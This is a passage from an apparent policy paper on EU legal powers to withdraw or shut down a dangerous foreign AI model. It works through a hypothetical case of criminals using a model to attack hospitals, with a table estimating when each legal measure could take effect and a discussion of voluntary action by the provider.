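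An exercise for a dangerous model would have to test other skills: persuading a foreign company to act, deciding whether the evidence justified an order, and getting 27 commissioners to approve it over a weekend. A single run would probably expose simple problems, such as a missing phone number or commissioners' staff who did not know what Article 93 was.

Several proposals could contribute to an EU plan for AI emergencies. The Action Plan includes guidance, due by the end of 2026, on how European organisations can get access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. This guidance should include contingency measures for when a provider or a foreign government cuts off access. Much of that preparation would also help if the EU itself restricted a model, since a hospital that can manage without the model can do so whether the order is American or European.

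*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by independent experts, aims among other things to protect Europeans from shocks caused by AI. It also treats guaranteed access to the most advanced models, most of which are foreign, as crucial for Europe. These aims can conflict, because if the EU relied on one American model for its hospitals and cyber defences, the Commission would find it much harder to order that model's withdrawal.

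The Next Web reports that two members of the US Congress have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off any model that cost at least $100 million to train. The EU could ask for the same capability and test it in exercises. This would help if a company lacked the means to switch off its model quickly, but not if it refused to do so. Hackers could also target a badly protected switch.

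A dedicated EU plan is open to objections. It would take time from a team that already struggles with its ordinary work, and a separate chain of command for AI could confuse people who are already following the Cyber Blueprint. Having an order drafted in advance might also tempt the Commission to use it too readily, which is what civil society groups feared about the DSA's crisis mechanism.

The objections about staffing and duplication are good reasons to keep the plan small. An annex to the Blueprint, an on-call rota, a template order and a yearly exercise would cost little and use existing structures. The worry about overuse is harder to answer, but without a plan the Commission would have the same powers and use them with less preparation. The plan could also require a review after a few days, which Article 93 does not.

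### The case: attacks on hospitals in four member states

Suppose that at 6 pm on Friday 15 January 2027, investigators discover that criminals are using an AI model to break into hospital networks in Spain, France, Germany and Poland. The model runs only on the servers of a company outside the EU. It finds weaknesses in the networks and writes the code to exploit them. Several emergency departments are already turning patients away. The AI Office calls the company, which refuses to act.

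The dates below depend on some further assumptions, most of which favour the Commission:

- The model's training compute exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, and the company released the model after August 2025.
- The attackers use it through the API, the company's own chatbot and a coding app from a small German firm.
- The Commission has designated the chatbot under the DSA, and the extra obligations already apply.
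- Investigators have logs that link the model to the attacks, and share them with the Commission on Friday evening.
- For the earliest dates, officials work all weekend, use every exception for urgent cases and meet no opposition from a commissioner or a court.
- For the slower dates, the Commission checks the evidence until Wednesday, briefly hears the company, and then allows two working days for consultation and three for the commissioners.

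Each date is when a measure would become legally binding, which is not necessarily when the attacks would stop.

| Power | First possible legal effect | Slower, realistic date | Step that causes most delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request to withdraw the model (AI Act, Article 93) | Sunday 17 January (estimate) | 27 January (estimate) | Checking the evidence and approving the text |
| Interim measures against the model (procedural regulation, Article 5(3)) | Sunday 17 January (estimate) | 5 February (estimate) | Showing a prima facie infringement |
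| AI Office order against the company's chatbot (AI Act, Article 75) | Monday 18 January (estimate) | 12 February (estimate) | Finding a legal ground for withdrawal |
| German order against the coding app | Monday 18 January (estimate) | 2 March (legal deadlines, after an estimated week of evaluation) | Hearing the firm and giving it time to comply |
| DSA crisis mechanism | Monday 18 January (legal deadline of 48 hours for the Board, then an estimate) | 27 January (estimate) | Agreeing on measures that the company chooses |
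| DSA interim measures | 22 January (estimate) | Mid-March (estimate) | Showing an infringement and a danger to users |
| Data protection order in one country | 20 January (observed: 2 days against DeepSeek) | 25 January (observed: 10 days from the ChatGPT leak to the order) | Finding a privacy breach |
| Fine for ignoring the Article 93 request | 9 February (legal deadline) | Summer 2027 (estimate) | The company's defence and access to the file |

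### What would take the time

The Commission could plausibly issue an order against the model itself on Sunday, but it would take a busy weekend. The AI Office would draft the order overnight, and other departments and the Legal Service would have most of Saturday to comment. On Sunday the commissioners could meet by video and the Commission could notify the company. The speed would depend heavily on whether investigators could confirm from the logs that the attackers were using this model. If they only suspected it, nobody could responsibly sign an order on Sunday.

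Even the later date for Article 93 depends on everyone hurrying. If the Commission gave other departments and the company the full ten working days at the same time, then used an ordinary written procedure, it could not make the request before about 10 February.

Interim measures could be just as fast because the company's refusal would itself be a sign that it had breached its duty to mitigate systemic risk. The later date allows a week for the company to answer questions about its safeguards, some days to study the answers, and the same internal approval as before. If the company fought the measures hard, the process could take much longer. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission needed four months after sending its objections, although that case was less urgent because no emergency departments had closed.

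The order against the chatbot has the weakest legal basis of the Commission's options under the AI Act, because helping someone attack a hospital may not break any rule that applies to chatbots in January 2027. But the company could face daily penalties if it ignored the order, so the Commission might try it alongside Article 93 to put some financial pressure on the company before a fine was possible.

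The German authority would have a better chance if it treated the coding app as a serious risk under the market surveillance rules, since it might not find a breach of the AI Act. The March date assumes that it finds a breach but uses the ordinary procedure. A German order would affect only one app in Germany, and extending it to the rest of the EU through the safeguard procedure could take until September. The small firm would probably have cut off the attackers by then, since it has no obvious reason to protect them.

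The data protection dates are realistic only if the company was also mishandling personal data.

On Sunday evening, the Commission might have a valid order, and the model might still be running. The Commission could not yet fine the company or order the model's hosts to cut it off. Hospitals would have to protect themselves in the meantime by disconnecting systems, fixing the weaknesses and calling in outside help. Police could look for the attackers. The company's home government might also be able to force a shutdown, so calling that government on Friday night could matter more than anything the Commission adopted on Sunday.

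### If the company acted voluntarily

A willing company could do far more on the first evening. It could close the attackers' accounts within about an hour of seeing the evidence and block similar requests from new accounts overnight, though these estimates depend on how well it monitors its model. It could probably also suspend the model completely before midnight, since Anthropic shut down Fable 5 about four and a half hours after the US order arrived.

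The company could therefore act about two days before the earliest plausible EU order. It would not have to prove an infringement, consult anyone or distinguish between users in the EU and elsewhere, which matters most if the attackers are outside Europe. It also has records of what the attackers asked the model to do, and could warn hospitals that had not yet noticed an intrusion.

Voluntary action has drawbacks too. The company might close the known accounts without fixing the underlying problem, or restore the model on Monday before anyone outside the company had tested the fix. The Commission should keep preparing an order even if the company promises to help. A draft is easy to abandon, and the company might keep its promise more carefully if it knew about the draft.

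The company might also reverse Friday's refusal if the Commission threatened an order. TikTok suspended its rewards programme two days after the Commission threatened to suspend it, so no order was needed. In the hospital case, the Commission could announce on Saturday morning that it planned to order the model off the market. The company's customers, investors and cloud suppliers would then start asking questions well before the commissioners met. If the company gave in on Saturday night, the threat would have worked about a day faster than the order.
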